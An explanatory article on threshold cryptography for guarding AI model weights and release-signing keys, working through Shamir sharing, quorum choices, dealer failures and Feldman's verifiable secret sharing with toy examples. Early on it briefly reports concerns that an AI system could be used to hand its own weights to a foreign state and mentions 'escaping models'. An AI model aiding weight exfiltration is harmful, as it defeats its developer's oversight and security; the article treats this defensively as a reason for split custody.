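# Splitting custody of AI model weights and release-signing keys: robust distributed key generation with verifiable secret sharing

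## What is being split, and how a secret can be shared

Threshold cryptography divides control of a cryptographic key among several parties, so that a set number of them must cooperate to use it. A key is a large secret number that lets anyone who knows it decrypt files locked with it or sign files in its owner's name. In a threshold scheme, each of n members (officials or bodies) holds a secret piece of the key, called a share. Any k members form a quorum and can use the key together. For example, a "6-of-9" scheme has nine members and a quorum of six. Five members who pool their shares should know no more about the key than someone with no shares.

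*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) described a way of splitting a number that later work still builds on. For decades, the method's main users were organisations with very valuable secrets, such as armed forces and the authorities that issue digital certificates. More recently, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited researchers to submit threshold schemes to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for public analysis. Its premise is that a single party with access to a key is a point of failure, since that party can leak the key, misuse it or lose it.

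### Why split the key to an AI model

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies them obtains the product of the developer's spending on data, algorithms and computing power, as the US research organisation RAND pointed out in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. A developer can keep weights as a discrete file on secured servers, whereas research know-how spreads through code, documents and conversation (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*). The usual advice, which RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* repeats, is to encrypt weights in storage and in transit and to restrict who can access them.

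Someone must still hold the encryption key. As Shamir noted, encrypting that key with another key only creates another key to protect. If one administrator holds the key, a thief needs to bribe, threaten or hack only that person. The administrator may also be the thief. A malicious insider could use a well-behaved AI system to hand its own weights to a foreign government, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

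A milder case has already occurred. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes how a worker at a contractor for the developer Anthropic got into a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations, and then let colleagues in. The case illustrates how one person's access can open a model to others. The article describes use of the model but no copying of weights. A split storage key would not have prevented that use, because the model was already running.

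Splitting custody also has a political purpose. An executive with sole control of the signing key could release a model over the objections of everyone else in the company, and a government with sole control of the weights could take a shared project for itself. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes splitting encrypted weights among founding states for that reason. Key-splitting is only a partial defence, though. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) judges that keeping weights from foreign states would take unprecedented security, and the custody of keys is one part of that.

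### The two custody tasks

A release-signing key is a private key used to authorise model files. The signer computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes, and signs the list of hashes with the key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) describes two such systems already in use for models: Sigstore Model Signing, from an open-source software-signing project, and the signatures NVIDIA puts on its model catalogue.

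A signature has no effect unless someone checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that publishers have begun to sign models, but that signatures must still be checked manually on the machines that download and run them. A signature also covers only the files it lists. Many people run a quantized copy, which a third party has compressed to fit a smaller computer. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of such copies and found none that recorded enough for an outsider to rebuild the file, byte for byte, from the original. A quorum's signature on the full-precision weights therefore gives no assurance about these copies.

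Shamir illustrated how k members can sign together with a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share of the signing key. A machine that accepts any three cards builds a temporary copy of the key, signs, and destroys the copy. The whole key exists briefly inside the machine, so anyone who has tampered with the machine can keep a copy. Modern threshold signing keeps the key divided throughout. Each member's computer does part of the calculation with its own share, and the parts combine into one signature. Brandão and Peralta require this signature to pass the standard check for an ordinary one, so users need no new software and need not know that a quorum produced it.

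The other task is to keep stored weights locked until a quorum agrees to open them. In principle one could apply Shamir's method to the weights themselves, but each share is as large as the secret, so nine members would store nine files the size of the model and bring at least six of them together at every use. The practical method puts two layers of keys in between:

1. A computer draws a random file key and encrypts the weights with it, using a fast conventional cipher.
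2. It encrypts the file key under the public half of a second key, the wrapping key, stores the small result next to the encrypted weights, and erases the file key.
3. To open the weights, k members jointly decrypt the file key with their shares of the private half of the wrapping key.

Only the private half of the wrapping key needs splitting, and it is a short number no matter how large the model is. The members have no part in the first two steps, so a developer can encrypt a new version every day without calling them together. The same wrapping key can be used for many files.

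*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a model file format with the same layering. The software encrypts each weight matrix under its own random key and wraps those keys under a master key. The paper assumes that a trustworthy service guards the keys, and it leaves the protection of that service out of scope. A quorum of members can guard the keys instead. After step 3, however, the file key and then the weights sit whole on some machine, where the split no longer protects them.

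If the members lose the signing key, they can create another and announce it, but if they lose the wrapping key and no other copy of the weights exists, the model is lost. Someone who steals the signing key can forge releases until users stop accepting that key. A thief with the wrapping key can decrypt every encrypted copy they already have, even after the members announce a new key.

*Thetacrypt* (2025), which describes a software service for such operations, calls joint signing a threshold signature and encryption with joint decryption a threshold cryptosystem. Both need a setup phase in which the members obtain their shares. Most of what can go wrong with custody can already go wrong during setup, and understanding how requires a little of the arithmetic.

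### Public and private keys

Many threshold schemes make their keys in a cyclic group of prime order. A group, for this purpose, is a finite set of numbers with a rule for multiplying and dividing any two of them that always gives a number in the set. It is cyclic if every element is a power of a single element, the generator g. The order is the number of elements, which here must be prime.

A toy group shows all of this. Multiply numbers as usual but keep only the remainder after dividing by 23, which mathematicians write "modulo 23". The powers of g = 2 are then:

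| Exponent x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^x modulo 23 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 9 | 18 | 13 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 1 |

The eleventh power is 1 and the powers then repeat, so the group has order 11. Exponents that differ by 11 give the same result, so 2^16 equals 2^5. Arithmetic on group elements is therefore modulo 23, but arithmetic on private keys and shares is modulo 11 because they are exponents.

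A private key is a random exponent x, and the public key is y = g^x. In the toy group, x = 5 gives the public key 2^5 = 32, which reduces to 9 modulo 23. Computing y from x is quick even for enormous numbers. Recovering x from y is the discrete logarithm problem. In the toy group, one can look up the answer in the table. In groups of the size that real systems use, the table would be too large to store, and nobody has published a practical method for finding x. Brandão and Peralta give a strength of about 128 bits for the standard elliptic-curve groups P-256 and Edwards25519, so an attacker with conventional computers would need roughly 2^128 steps.

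Nobody has proved that a shortcut is impossible. A large quantum computer would provide one, so Brandão and Peralta classify elliptic-curve keys as quantum-vulnerable. This matters more for the wrapping key than for the signing key, because a thief can copy encrypted weights now and decrypt them later if such a computer is built.

### Shamir's scheme

Shamir began from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock a cabinet so that it opens only when six or more are present. With ordinary padlocks, they need 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. They need that many locks because every group of five must lack the key to some lock that any sixth person can open, and there are 462 ways to choose five people from eleven. Shamir's scheme replaces the padlocks with one number per person.

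His method uses the fact that k points with different x values determine exactly one polynomial of degree k − 1 or less. For example, two points determine a straight line, and three determine a parabola. To share a secret with a quorum of k, someone takes a polynomial whose constant term is the secret and whose other k − 1 coefficients are random, and gives each member one point on it.

Take the private key 5 from the toy group, five members and a quorum of three. The random coefficients come out as 3 and 2, so the polynomial is

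f(X) = 5 + 3X + 2X² modulo 11.

Member 1 receives f(1), member 2 receives f(2), and so on. For member 2 the sum is 5 + 6 + 8 = 19, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 11. The five members hold 10, 8, 10, 5 and 4. Members 1 and 3 hold the same number, which is harmless because each share is used together with its holder's position. No member has position 0, because f(0) is the secret.

Three members recover f(0) as a weighted sum of their shares. The weight for member i is the product, over each other member j in the quorum, of j/(j − i). For members 1, 2 and 3 the weights are 3, −3 and 1, and the sum is

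3·10 − 3·8 + 1·10 = 16 = 5 modulo 11.

Any other three members can also recover the secret. For members 2, 4 and 5, the weights are 7, 6 and 10. Division modulo 11 means multiplying by the number whose product with the divisor is 1, so dividing by 3 means multiplying by 4, because 3·4 = 12 ≡ 1 (mod 11). The weighted shares add up to 56 + 30 + 40 = 126, which again leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 11. The weights depend only on which members take part, so they can be public.

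Now suppose that members 1 and 2 conspire. They know their own shares, 10 and 8, and that the secret equals 3·10 − 3·8 plus member 3's share, or 6 plus a number they do not have. If that number is 5, the secret is 0, and the polynomial 5X + 5X² fits both of their shares. If it is 1, the secret is 7, and 7 + 3X² fits equally well. Each of the eleven possible secrets goes with exactly one polynomial through their two points. Because the coefficients were random, all eleven are equally likely, so the conspirators have learned nothing about the secret and more computing power would not help them.

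This holds only if every random coefficient is drawn uniformly from the full range, including zero, as Shamir's rule requires. Suppose a programmer forbids 0 as the coefficient of X² to make sure the curve is a parabola. Members 1 and 2 can then rule out 1 as the secret, because the only polynomial that fits that secret and their points is the straight line 1 + 9X.

Once the public key is published, the secrecy of a split private key depends on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms as well as on Shamir's algebra. Anyone who sees y = 9 could in principle determine x, and only that difficulty prevents it. Two shares still add nothing to what the public key already reveals.

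In return, the group makes it possible to compute with a key that nobody assembles. Suppose members 1, 2 and 3 each raise 2 to the power of their share, modulo 23, and publish the results, which are 12, 3 and 12. Adding exponents corresponds to multiplying group elements, so anyone can use the weights 3, −3 and 1 as exponents and compute the public key, 12³ · 3⁻³ · 12 = 9 modulo 23. The result depends on all three shares, but no member has disclosed one. Threshold decryption and signing use the same method.

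### Cheating members and the four goals

Cryptographers call an adversary passive if the members it has corrupted only pool what they hold, as the conspirators have done so far. An active adversary can make corrupted members send anything, or nothing. If member 3 submits 7 instead of its true share, 10, the quorum computes 30 − 24 + 7 = 13 and gets 2 as the key. The members can see that something is wrong, because 2² is 4 and the public key is 9, but Shamir's scheme gives them no way to tell whose share was false.

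Brandão and Peralta ask designers to consider two further powers an adversary might have. An adaptive adversary chooses whom to corrupt while the protocol is running, based on what it has seen. A mobile adversary moves from member to member over months or years, and may collect new shares faster than the custodians discover the old thefts. Both are plausible when the custodians are officials who hold office for years and whose names are public.

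Against an active adversary, custodians want four things:

- Nobody ever holds the whole key, even for a moment and even at its creation. In the toy example somebody wrote down the polynomial, and that person knew that x was 5 before any member had a share.
- All shares fit one key. Had member 3 received 7 from the start, members 1, 2 and 3 would recover 2 while members 1, 2 and 4 would recover 5. A group could store its weights under such a key and learn years later that some quorums cannot open them.
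- Nobody steers the key. It must come out as if drawn by lot from all possible values, because a participant who can push it towards a short list of candidates can afterwards try them all.
- Nobody can prevent the key's creation or its use. A member who falls ill, loses a share or refuses to answer should not be able to stop the others, provided that enough honest members remain.

A scheme can be proven secure against active adversaries and still fail on the last point. Brandão and Peralta accept designs in which a corrupted member can abort the run, as long as availability is not critical to the application. Availability is critical for a body that may have to unlock a model or sign a corrected release against one member's wishes.

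## Deciding who holds shares and how many must agree

Raising the quorum k makes the key harder to steal but easier to block or lose. A coalition of k − 1 members learns nothing about the key, but if n − k + 1 of the n members refuse, die or lose their shares, the rest are too few to use it.

Election systems must also keep a decryption key out of any one official's hands, and the number of key-holders they require ranges from one to all. In *REACTIVE*, Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira review how these systems appoint key-holders, whom they call trustees. Estonia's internet voting system has long decrypted all ballots with one key in a tamper-resistant device. Backups protect the count if the device fails, but a thief then needs only one of the copies. With n copies held by different people, this amounts to a 1-of-n scheme. The web voting system Helios uses an n-of-n scheme, so a thief needs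 every trustee's key, but losing a single key stops the count.

The table gives the arithmetic for five schemes. The secrecy bound, t, is the size of the largest coalition that learns nothing about the secret. The fault bound, f, is the largest number of members who can be absent or misbehave without preventing the others from finishing correctly. When members use the key, f can be at most n − k, since k honest members must remain.

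| Scheme | Secrecy bound, t = k − 1 | Refusals tolerated, n − k | Refusals that block use, n − k + 1 | False shares tolerated if members can check shares, n − k | False shares corrected if they cannot, whole part of (n − k)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3-of-5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5-of-9 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 6-of-9 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 7-of-7 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

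The secrecy bound and the number of tolerable refusals always add up to n − 1. With nine members the total is eight, and moving from 5-of-9 to 6-of-9 raises the secrecy bound from four to five but lowers the number of tolerable refusals from four to three. Only a larger group improves both. Going from 3-of-5 to 5-of-9 raises each from two to four, but requires recruiting, protecting and bringing together four more people.

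The right choices can differ between the two custody tasks. A signing key can be replaced, so the risk of a high quorum is tolerable unless a corrected release is urgent. The wrapping key cannot be replaced, which is a reason to have more members rather than weaken either protection.

### False shares

A member who submits a false share does more harm than one who stays away, because the others may not know which share to discard. The earlier 3-of-5 example had the private key 5 and the shares 10, 8, 10, 5 and 4. Suppose all five members submit shares, but member 3 lies and submits 7 instead of 10. The true polynomial, 5 + 3X + 2X², still passes through the other four points. No other polynomial of degree two or less can pass through four of the five submitted points, because it would match the true one at three or more points, and three points determine the polynomial. The members can therefore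 recover the key and identify member 3's share as false.

Two liars can defeat this method. If members 4 and 5 add 6 and 1 to their shares, modulo 11, they submit 0 and 5. The polynomial 7 + 3X² then passes through the points of members 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the group concludes that the key is 7 and that member 3, who told the truth, is the liar. Members 4 and 5 can do this without knowing anyone else's share, because the amounts they add are the values of (X − 1)(X − 2) at their own positions, and that expression is zero at positions 1 and 2.

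Counting points gives the general limit on false shares. If e of the n shares are false, the true polynomial passes through the other n − e points. A wrong polynomial can pass through at most k − 1 of those points and all e false ones, for a total of k − 1 + e. The true polynomial is sure to fit more points than any wrong one only if n − e is greater than k − 1 + e, so 2e can be at most n − k.

Members do better if they can check each share. Katz explains in *Round-Optimal Fully Secure Distributed Key Generation* that many protocols therefore give everyone a commitment to every share. A commitment is a published value that fixes a secret number and lets others check statements about it. Here it is the generator raised to the power of the share. In the toy group, member 3's share is 10, so the commitment is 2¹⁰ = 12 modulo 23. The false share 7 gives 2⁷ = 13, so the others reject it. They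 can discard every false share this way and succeed as long as k true shares remain.

Without commitments, members who know the public key can still try every group of k shares until one produces a matching key. There are 10 groups in a 3-of-5 scheme and 84 in a 6-of-9, but about 5.2 million in a 13-of-25.

### A lost key in the 2025 IACR election

If every shareholder must take part, one lost share can make decryption impossible. This happened to the International Association for Cryptologic Research, which used the Helios voting system in October and November 2025 to elect three directors and four officers. The three members of its election committee were the trustees. According to the association's statement, reproduced in Gutmann (2025), *When your security is too secure*, all three had to provide decryption shares so that no two could collude to learn individual votes or determine the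 outcome. One of them had "irretrievably lost their private key" through an honest mistake, so nobody could decrypt the result.

The association reran the election from 21 November to 20 December, with two of the three keys now enough, NDTV reported. The trustee who had lost the key resigned. heise online's *WTF* reports that trustees must also follow a defined procedure for handling their keys, and describes the new threshold as a slight weakening of security. In the table's terms, the secrecy bound fell from two to one. A reader of Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, asked whether two trustees could now collude. They could, which the original rule was meant to prevent. A 3-of-4 scheme would have kept the protection against two colluding trustees and survived the loss of one key, and a 3-of-5 scheme would have survived the loss of two.

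One reason to choose n-of-n is its simplicity. In Helios, each trustee generates a key pair alone, and anyone can multiply the public keys into one. Benaloh and colleagues point out that this takes about a dozen lines of Python, which a knowledgeable trustee can read during the ceremony, whereas a true threshold protocol needs several rounds of messages and much more code. They also describe how to get 2-of-3 from the simple version. Three trustees sit around a table and each gives a copy of their private key to the person on their left, so any two of them hold all three keys.

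For larger groups, they describe trustees who work in pairs, with both members of a pair holding the same key. This arrangement has no single quorum. With six trustees in three pairs, three people can decrypt if they come from different pairs, but four people from two pairs cannot. If both copies of one pair's key are lost, no one can decrypt. An evaluation of such a scheme therefore has to consider which coalitions can act, as well as how large they are.

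### Nine states and a two-thirds rule

Forethought has proposed an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hold parts of the encrypted weights, and two thirds of them would have to agree to decryption "if technically feasible". A footnote in the newsletter edition, *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests Shamir's method or something similar. The arrangement is meant to guard against defection by the United States, for example if it seized the project's data centres after AGI had been built there.

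Two thirds of nine is six, so this is a 6-of-9 scheme. Five states together learn nothing from their shares, and any four can keep the weights locked by refusing to take part. These consequences follow from the table but are not in the proposal. The first five countries on the list form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. They are one share short of a quorum, but in a 5-of-9 scheme they could open the weights alone. The other four, which Forethought includes because chip production depends on them, are just enough to block a 6-of-9 quorum.

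Control of the key would not follow the project's voting rules, however. Releasing weights would count as a major decision, which requires two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founding members. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it could block any such decision. It could not block use of the key, because six of the other eight founders could decrypt the weights without it.

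Designers could build the veto into the key by splitting the key into two numbers that add up to it. They would give one number to the United States and divide the other among the remaining eight holders so that any five could reconstruct it. If the United States lost its number, the weights would be lost. Whichever rule the founders prefer, they would need to decide whether the key should enforce the vote or act as a separate check on it.

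Half of the project's computing power would be on US territory, and split custody does not protect a model already running there. For that situation, Forethought relies on kill switches that the leaders of all founding members would have access to. Forethought describes the note as work in progress and expects its specifics to be wrong, so the numbers are better read as a worked example than as a settled design.

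### Why full security needs an honest majority

The table covers using an existing key. Creating a key without a dealer puts a stricter limit on how many members can be corrupted. Katz calls key generation fully secure if corrupted members can neither influence the public key nor stop the honest members from obtaining correct output. He notes that no protocol can achieve this unless fewer than half of the members are corrupted (an honest majority). This follows from Richard Cleve's result about coin tossing.

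Suppose two people who distrust each other want to toss a fair coin by exchanging messages. If one stops replying, the other must still end up with heads or tails, because otherwise the one who stopped could cancel any toss that was going badly. Each person therefore always has a fallback result in case the other stops replying. The two fallbacks are independent fair coins before the first message, so they agree half the time, but they must always agree after the last message.

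If the protocol has m messages, the chance of agreement rises from 1/2 to 1 in m steps, so some step must raise it by at least 1/(2m). Around that step, one person has information about the result that the other's fallback does not yet reflect. This person can continue if the result looks favourable and quit if it does not, biasing the coin. Cleve proved that some such strategy always produces a bias at least proportional to 1/m. Longer protocols reduce the bias but cannot make it negligible.

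The same reasoning applies to a group of nine. If five members act as one of the two people and four as the other, a protocol that stays fair whichever five members are corrupted would also be fair for two people. Cleve showed that no such two-person protocol exists.

The same limit applies to key generation because a fully secure protocol would let honest members toss a fair coin. They would all end with the same public key, chosen uniformly at random whatever the others did. They could call the result heads if the key fell in the lower half of the possible values and tails otherwise. Fair coin tossing is impossible when half or more of the group is corrupted, so fully secure key generation is too.

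Neither Katz nor Forethought applies this to nine states, but the result follows from simple arithmetic. Full security against four corrupted members is possible because the five honest members are a majority. A 5-of-9 scheme can therefore keep the key secret from four corrupted members and still guarantee a usable key. A 6-of-9 scheme is meant to keep the key secret from five members, but it cannot have full security against five because they are more than half of the group.

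A scheme can have full security against every coalition up to its secrecy bound only if n is at least 2k − 1. Any two-thirds rule fails this condition once there are more than three members. With two more founders, a 6-of-11 scheme would meet the condition and could have full security against five members, but six of eleven is less than two thirds.

Some protocols, but not all, let designers set separate bounds on how many corrupted members the scheme can tolerate for secrecy and for robustness. Designers who want 6-of-9 can then aim for secrecy against five corrupted members and robustness against three. Robustness cannot extend to four, because the five remaining members could not use the key even if they managed to create it. Four or five corrupted members may be able to stop the scheme but should still not learn the key. Brandão and Peralta include a heading for "Differentiated thresholds"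 in their security requirements.

Benaloh and colleagues show that the secrecy half of this aim can be achieved. They prove that with the key generation used in Belenios, another voting system, encrypted messages stay secret from k − 1 corrupted trustees for any k up to n. The proof assumes that the encryption is secure and that the attacker chose whom to corrupt before the run began. It does not guarantee that the run will finish.

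Choosing a high quorum with an unsuitable protocol can make secrecy worse. Many systems follow a design by Torben Pedersen, who assumed that n is at least 2k − 1. Benaloh and colleagues describe an attack on it that works whenever there are too few honest members to reconstruct a corrupted member's secret from the shares they receive. In a 6-of-9 scheme, four corrupted members could fix the public key so that they know the whole private key, even though the rules appear to require six. In a 5-of-9 scheme, the attack needs five members, who could use the key anyway. Extra proofs during setup, such as those in Belenios, prevent the attack, so officials who raise k above a bare majority need to confirm that their protocol includes them.

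### Whether members fail independently

All these numbers are based on the assumption that each member has to be corrupted separately. Suppose a thief has a one-in-twenty chance of stealing any given share, independently of the others. The chance of stealing at least six of nine is then about one in 870,000. But if all nine members run the same program, and it has a one-in-a-hundred chance of containing a flaw that leaks shares, the overall chance of theft rises to roughly one in a hundred, and raising the quorum barely reduces it.

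Election trustees often depend on one another in this way. According to Benaloh and colleagues, they typically use identical software, often on devices that the organisers supply, and press the buttons they are told to. Corrupted equipment could show trustees what they expect to see while sending their secrets elsewhere. Appointing experts does not solve the problem, because they too usually have to use tools from a single source. Ideally each trustee would bring their own device and independently written software, but Benaloh and colleagues know of no deployment that works like this. They offer these remarks as general observations rather than a survey. Officials guarding a valuable model may have larger budgets than a local election board, but they would be just as tempted to buy nine identical devices and install the same program on each.

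Anything that members have in common, such as a supplier, employer, government or program, could affect several shares at once. Anyone who can reach k shares can reconstruct the key, and anyone who can reach n − k + 1 can prevent its use. To guard against both, no common cause should affect more shares than the smaller of k − 1 and n − k, which is four in a 5-of-9 scheme and three in a 6-of-9 scheme. Three independently written programs, each used by three members, would stay within this limit in either scheme. If five members used one program and four used another, a flaw in the first could reveal the key in a 5-of-9 scheme, and a fault in either could prevent its use in a 6-of-9 scheme.

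Some shared weaknesses that could compromise several members are easy to miss. During key generation, members send one another secret numbers over encrypted connections, and they need to verify who is at the other end. Benaloh and colleagues warn that relying on certificates from one central authority for this may undermine the trust that the scheme was meant to distribute. An authority that issued false certificates could pose as several members at once. A courier, a cloud provider or an IT department that looks after several members' devices can pose a similar risk.

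The same count applies to employers. A developer that employs five of the nine members can direct them to open a 5-of-9 key. Those five cannot open a 6-of-9 key alone, but the developer can still block its use by telling them to refuse. Outside members help only if they are free to refuse. A consultant who depends on the developer for most of their income may count as another employee.

A court or ministry with authority over k members might order them to decrypt a model, and one with authority over n − k + 1 might forbid them to take part, which would block decryption. A member who obeys such an order affects the scheme in the same way as one who has taken a bribe. If all nine members live under one government, they may offer little more protection against its orders than a single custodian would. Spreading members across countries reduces this risk, although allied governments can coordinate,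 as the position of the Five Eyes states in Forethought's plan illustrates.

These ties can also change after the key is created, for example when members move to new employers or countries, or when two suppliers merge. Whoever runs the scheme therefore needs a record of each member's employer, jurisdiction, device and software, and should repeat the count whenever an entry changes.

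## Letting one party deal the shares: what checking fixes and what it cannot

The simplest way to set up a 6-of-9 scheme is for one party to make the key, split it and hand out the pieces. Cryptographers call this party a trusted dealer. It could be a security officer, an outside firm or a machine, and its work takes four steps:

1. Draw a random private key x and publish the public key g^x.
2. Split x into n shares by Shamir's method.
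3. Send each member one share over a private connection.
4. Erase the key, the polynomial's coefficients and every copy of the shares.

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (RFC 9591), by Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, describes how a quorum can produce one signature from separate shares of a key. The Internet Research Task Force published it for information, not as a standard. Key generation is officially outside its scope, but for completeness an appendix specifies how a single dealer can generate and share out a key. Every worked example it provides for testing starts with a dealer who splits a key 2-of-3.

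With a dealer, the members don't need to exchange any messages, so none of them can influence the key. Cleve's result, which rules out full security once half the members are corrupted, does not apply because the members all trust the party that draws the key. An honest dealer can create a sound 6-of-9 key even if five of the nine members are corrupt.

A dealer can also split almost any kind of key. Shamir's method works on any number, and a long key can be cut into pieces, so the dealer can generate the key with an ordinary, well-tested program and split it afterwards. Protocols without a dealer are more restricted. Komlo, Goldberg and Stebila, in *A Formal Treatment of Distributed Key Generation, and New Constructions*, give a general recipe for such protocols but leave open how to extend it to lattice-based keys, which are designed to resist quantum computers. This favours using a dealer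 for a wrapping key that has to protect weights for many years. The members still need a way to decrypt with their separate shares, or they have to reassemble the key on some machine every time they use it.

An organisation may already make its keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer that creates and uses keys without releasing them. Such an organisation can keep its device, staff and procedures, and add only a step that splits each key into shares.

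### How a dealer can fail

Connolly and colleagues trust the dealer to generate good randomness, delete the secret values after handing out the shares, and keep them confidential. A dealer can break that trust by keeping a copy of the key or generating it from poor randomness. It can also hand out inconsistent shares.

If the dealer keeps a copy of the key, it defeats the scheme even though every share is valid. With a copy of the signing key, the dealer can sign a release alone. Threshold signatures made under RFC 9591 pass the same check as a single signer's, so nobody could tell the dealer's signature from the quorum's. With a copy of the wrapping key, the dealer can decrypt any encrypted copy of the weights it obtains, and no member's records would show it.

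Even an honest dealer can expose the key, because a copy may survive in a backup, a crash report or memory that the computer wrote to disk. Anyone who finds k shares, or the coefficients and one share, can also compute the key. In the toy example, someone who knows the coefficients 3 and 2 can subtract them from member 1's share, 10, to get the private key, 5.

A key is badly chosen if somebody can guess it. Connolly and colleagues require the dealer to derive the key from at least as many bytes of randomness as the key is long, which is 32 bytes for the standard curve P-256. If a faulty random-number generator supplies only four unpredictable bytes, there are about 4.3 billion possible keys. A computer that checks 100,000 of them a second against the public key would try them all in about twelve hours. Predictable coefficients are also dangerous, because they would let member 1 do the subtraction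 above.

A dishonest dealer can deliberately choose a key that it can recompute later, for example by hashing a long phrase that only it knows. The key looks random to everyone else. The dealer can erase every trace of it in front of witnesses and compute it again the next day.

Shares that do not fit together make the key unusable for some quorums. In the toy example, the members of a 3-of-5 scheme should hold 10, 8, 10, 5 and 4. Suppose the dealer gives member 3 a 9 instead of a 10. Members 1, 2 and 3 then compute 3·10 − 3·8 + 9 = 15, which is 4 modulo 11, while members 1, 2 and 4 still recover 5. Each of the six quorums that include member 3 recovers a different wrong key:

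| Quorum | Key recovered |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 7 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 9 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 2 |
| 2, 3, 5 | 10 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 6 |
| Any three without member 3 | 5 |

Nobody notices the mistake when the shares arrive, because each member sees only one random-looking number. If members 1, 2 and 4 sign every release, the mistake can stay hidden for years, until one of them is away and member 3 steps in.

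A software fault or a copying error could produce bad shares, but a dealer could also hand them out deliberately. If it gives true shares to members 1, 2 and 3 and unrelated numbers to members 4 and 5, the intended 3-of-5 scheme becomes 3-of-3. Each of the first three members then has a veto, and one of them may be the dealer's ally.

Members can detect inconsistent shares by signing test messages. In a 3-of-5 scheme, suppose members 1 and 2 sign one message with member 3, another with member 4 and a third with member 5, and all three signatures are valid. The key and the shares of members 1 and 2 determine the polynomial, so each valid signature shows that the third signer's share lies on it. A k-of-n scheme needs n − k + 1 tests, or four for 6-of-9. This method works for any kind of key that a quorum can use jointly, but a failed test does not show whether the dealer sent a false share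 or a member used one.

### Feldman's check on each share

Verifiable secret sharing (VSS) lets each member check their share as soon as it arrives. In *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing*, Feldman (1987) explained why a dealer's signature on each share is not enough. The signature stops a member from later passing off an invented number as the dealer's, but the dealer can still sign a wrong share. Feldman wanted a test that guarantees that any quorum whose shares pass it will recover the same secret.

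In earlier solutions, the dealer had to prove this by exchanging messages with the members. In Feldman's scheme, only the dealer sends anything, so Feldman could suggest sharing a secret among an entire nation. In the version now in common use, the dealer publishes a commitment to each coefficient, which is the generator raised to the power of that coefficient. For the toy coefficients 5, 3 and 2, the commitments are 2⁵ = 9, 2³ = 8 and 2² = 4 modulo 23. The first commitment is the public key.

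Member i then checks whether

2^share = 9 · 8^i · 4^(i²) modulo 23.

For member 3, the right-hand side is 9 · 8³ · 4⁹ = 9 · 6 · 13 = 12. The true share, 10, gives 2¹⁰ = 12, which matches. The false share, 9, gives 2⁹ = 6, so member 3 knows that something is wrong. The test works because the right-hand side is 2 raised to the power 5 + 3·3 + 2·9, which is f(3). Member 3 has repeated the dealer's calculation in the exponent without learning the coefficients 5, 3 or 2.

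More computing power would not help a dealer get a false share accepted. Each element of the toy group has only one exponent from 0 to 10, so only one share can pass each member's check.

The commitments reveal nothing beyond the public key, because members 1 and 2 could have worked them out themselves. From 2^f(1) = 12, 2^f(2) = 3 and the public key, 9, they can compute 3 · 12⁻² · 9 = 16. This is the square of the last commitment, 4, and the middle one follows. Under a similar definition of secrecy from Komlo and colleagues, a coalition smaller than the quorum learns nothing extra if someone who knew only the public key could have produced a convincing imitation of everything it saw. Katz adds that revealing g^x is no problem in key generation, because the members want to publish it anyway.

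Anyone can use the same product to compute the commitments that expose false shares when members later use the key. In the toy example, these commitments are 12, 3, 12, 9 and 16.

The check is sound only if members confirm that there are exactly k commitments, as Komlo and colleagues require. Suppose the dealer adds a term X³ to the polynomial and publishes a fourth commitment, 2. The shares become 0, 5, 4, 3 and 8. A program that multiplies together however many commitments it receives will accept all five shares. But it now takes four points to determine the polynomial, so the dealer has secretly raised the quorum from three to four, and members 1, 2 and 3 recover 0 instead of 5.

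Every member must also receive the same commitments. A dealer who writes to each one separately can send member 3 the false share 9 with the commitments 16, 8 and 4. The check passes, since 16 · 8³ · 4⁹ = 6 = 2⁹, but these commitments belong to a polynomial whose constant term is 4. A blog post, *VSS Forgery Against Bad Broadcast Channels*, describes how a cheat could forge the proof for any public key without knowing the private one. For example, the cheat can choose a share for each recipient and then solve for a last commitment that makes that recipient's equation balance. The members might then encrypt weights under that key and be unable to decrypt them.

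VSS therefore relies on a broadcast channel, a way to publish a message so that all members provably receive the same one. Connolly and colleagues instruct members to abort if their copies of the commitments differ. Members who meet in person can check by reading out a hash of the commitments. They should compare hashes directly with one another, because a dealer who relayed them could tell each member the hash that member expects.

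### Complaints and public answers

Member 3 now knows that the share is false, but the other four members do not. Katz points out that the next step depends on the protocol. Under RFC 9591, the member must abort, and people then investigate by other means. Aborting is reasonable if the dealer can easily start again, but this rule also lets any member stop the run by claiming that a check failed.

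The members could instead vote on whether their shares passed. Up to f of those who approve may be lying, so the group needs k + f approvals to be sure that k honest members hold good shares. In a 3-of-5 scheme with two corrupted members, all five must approve, so either corrupted member can block the key by withholding approval.

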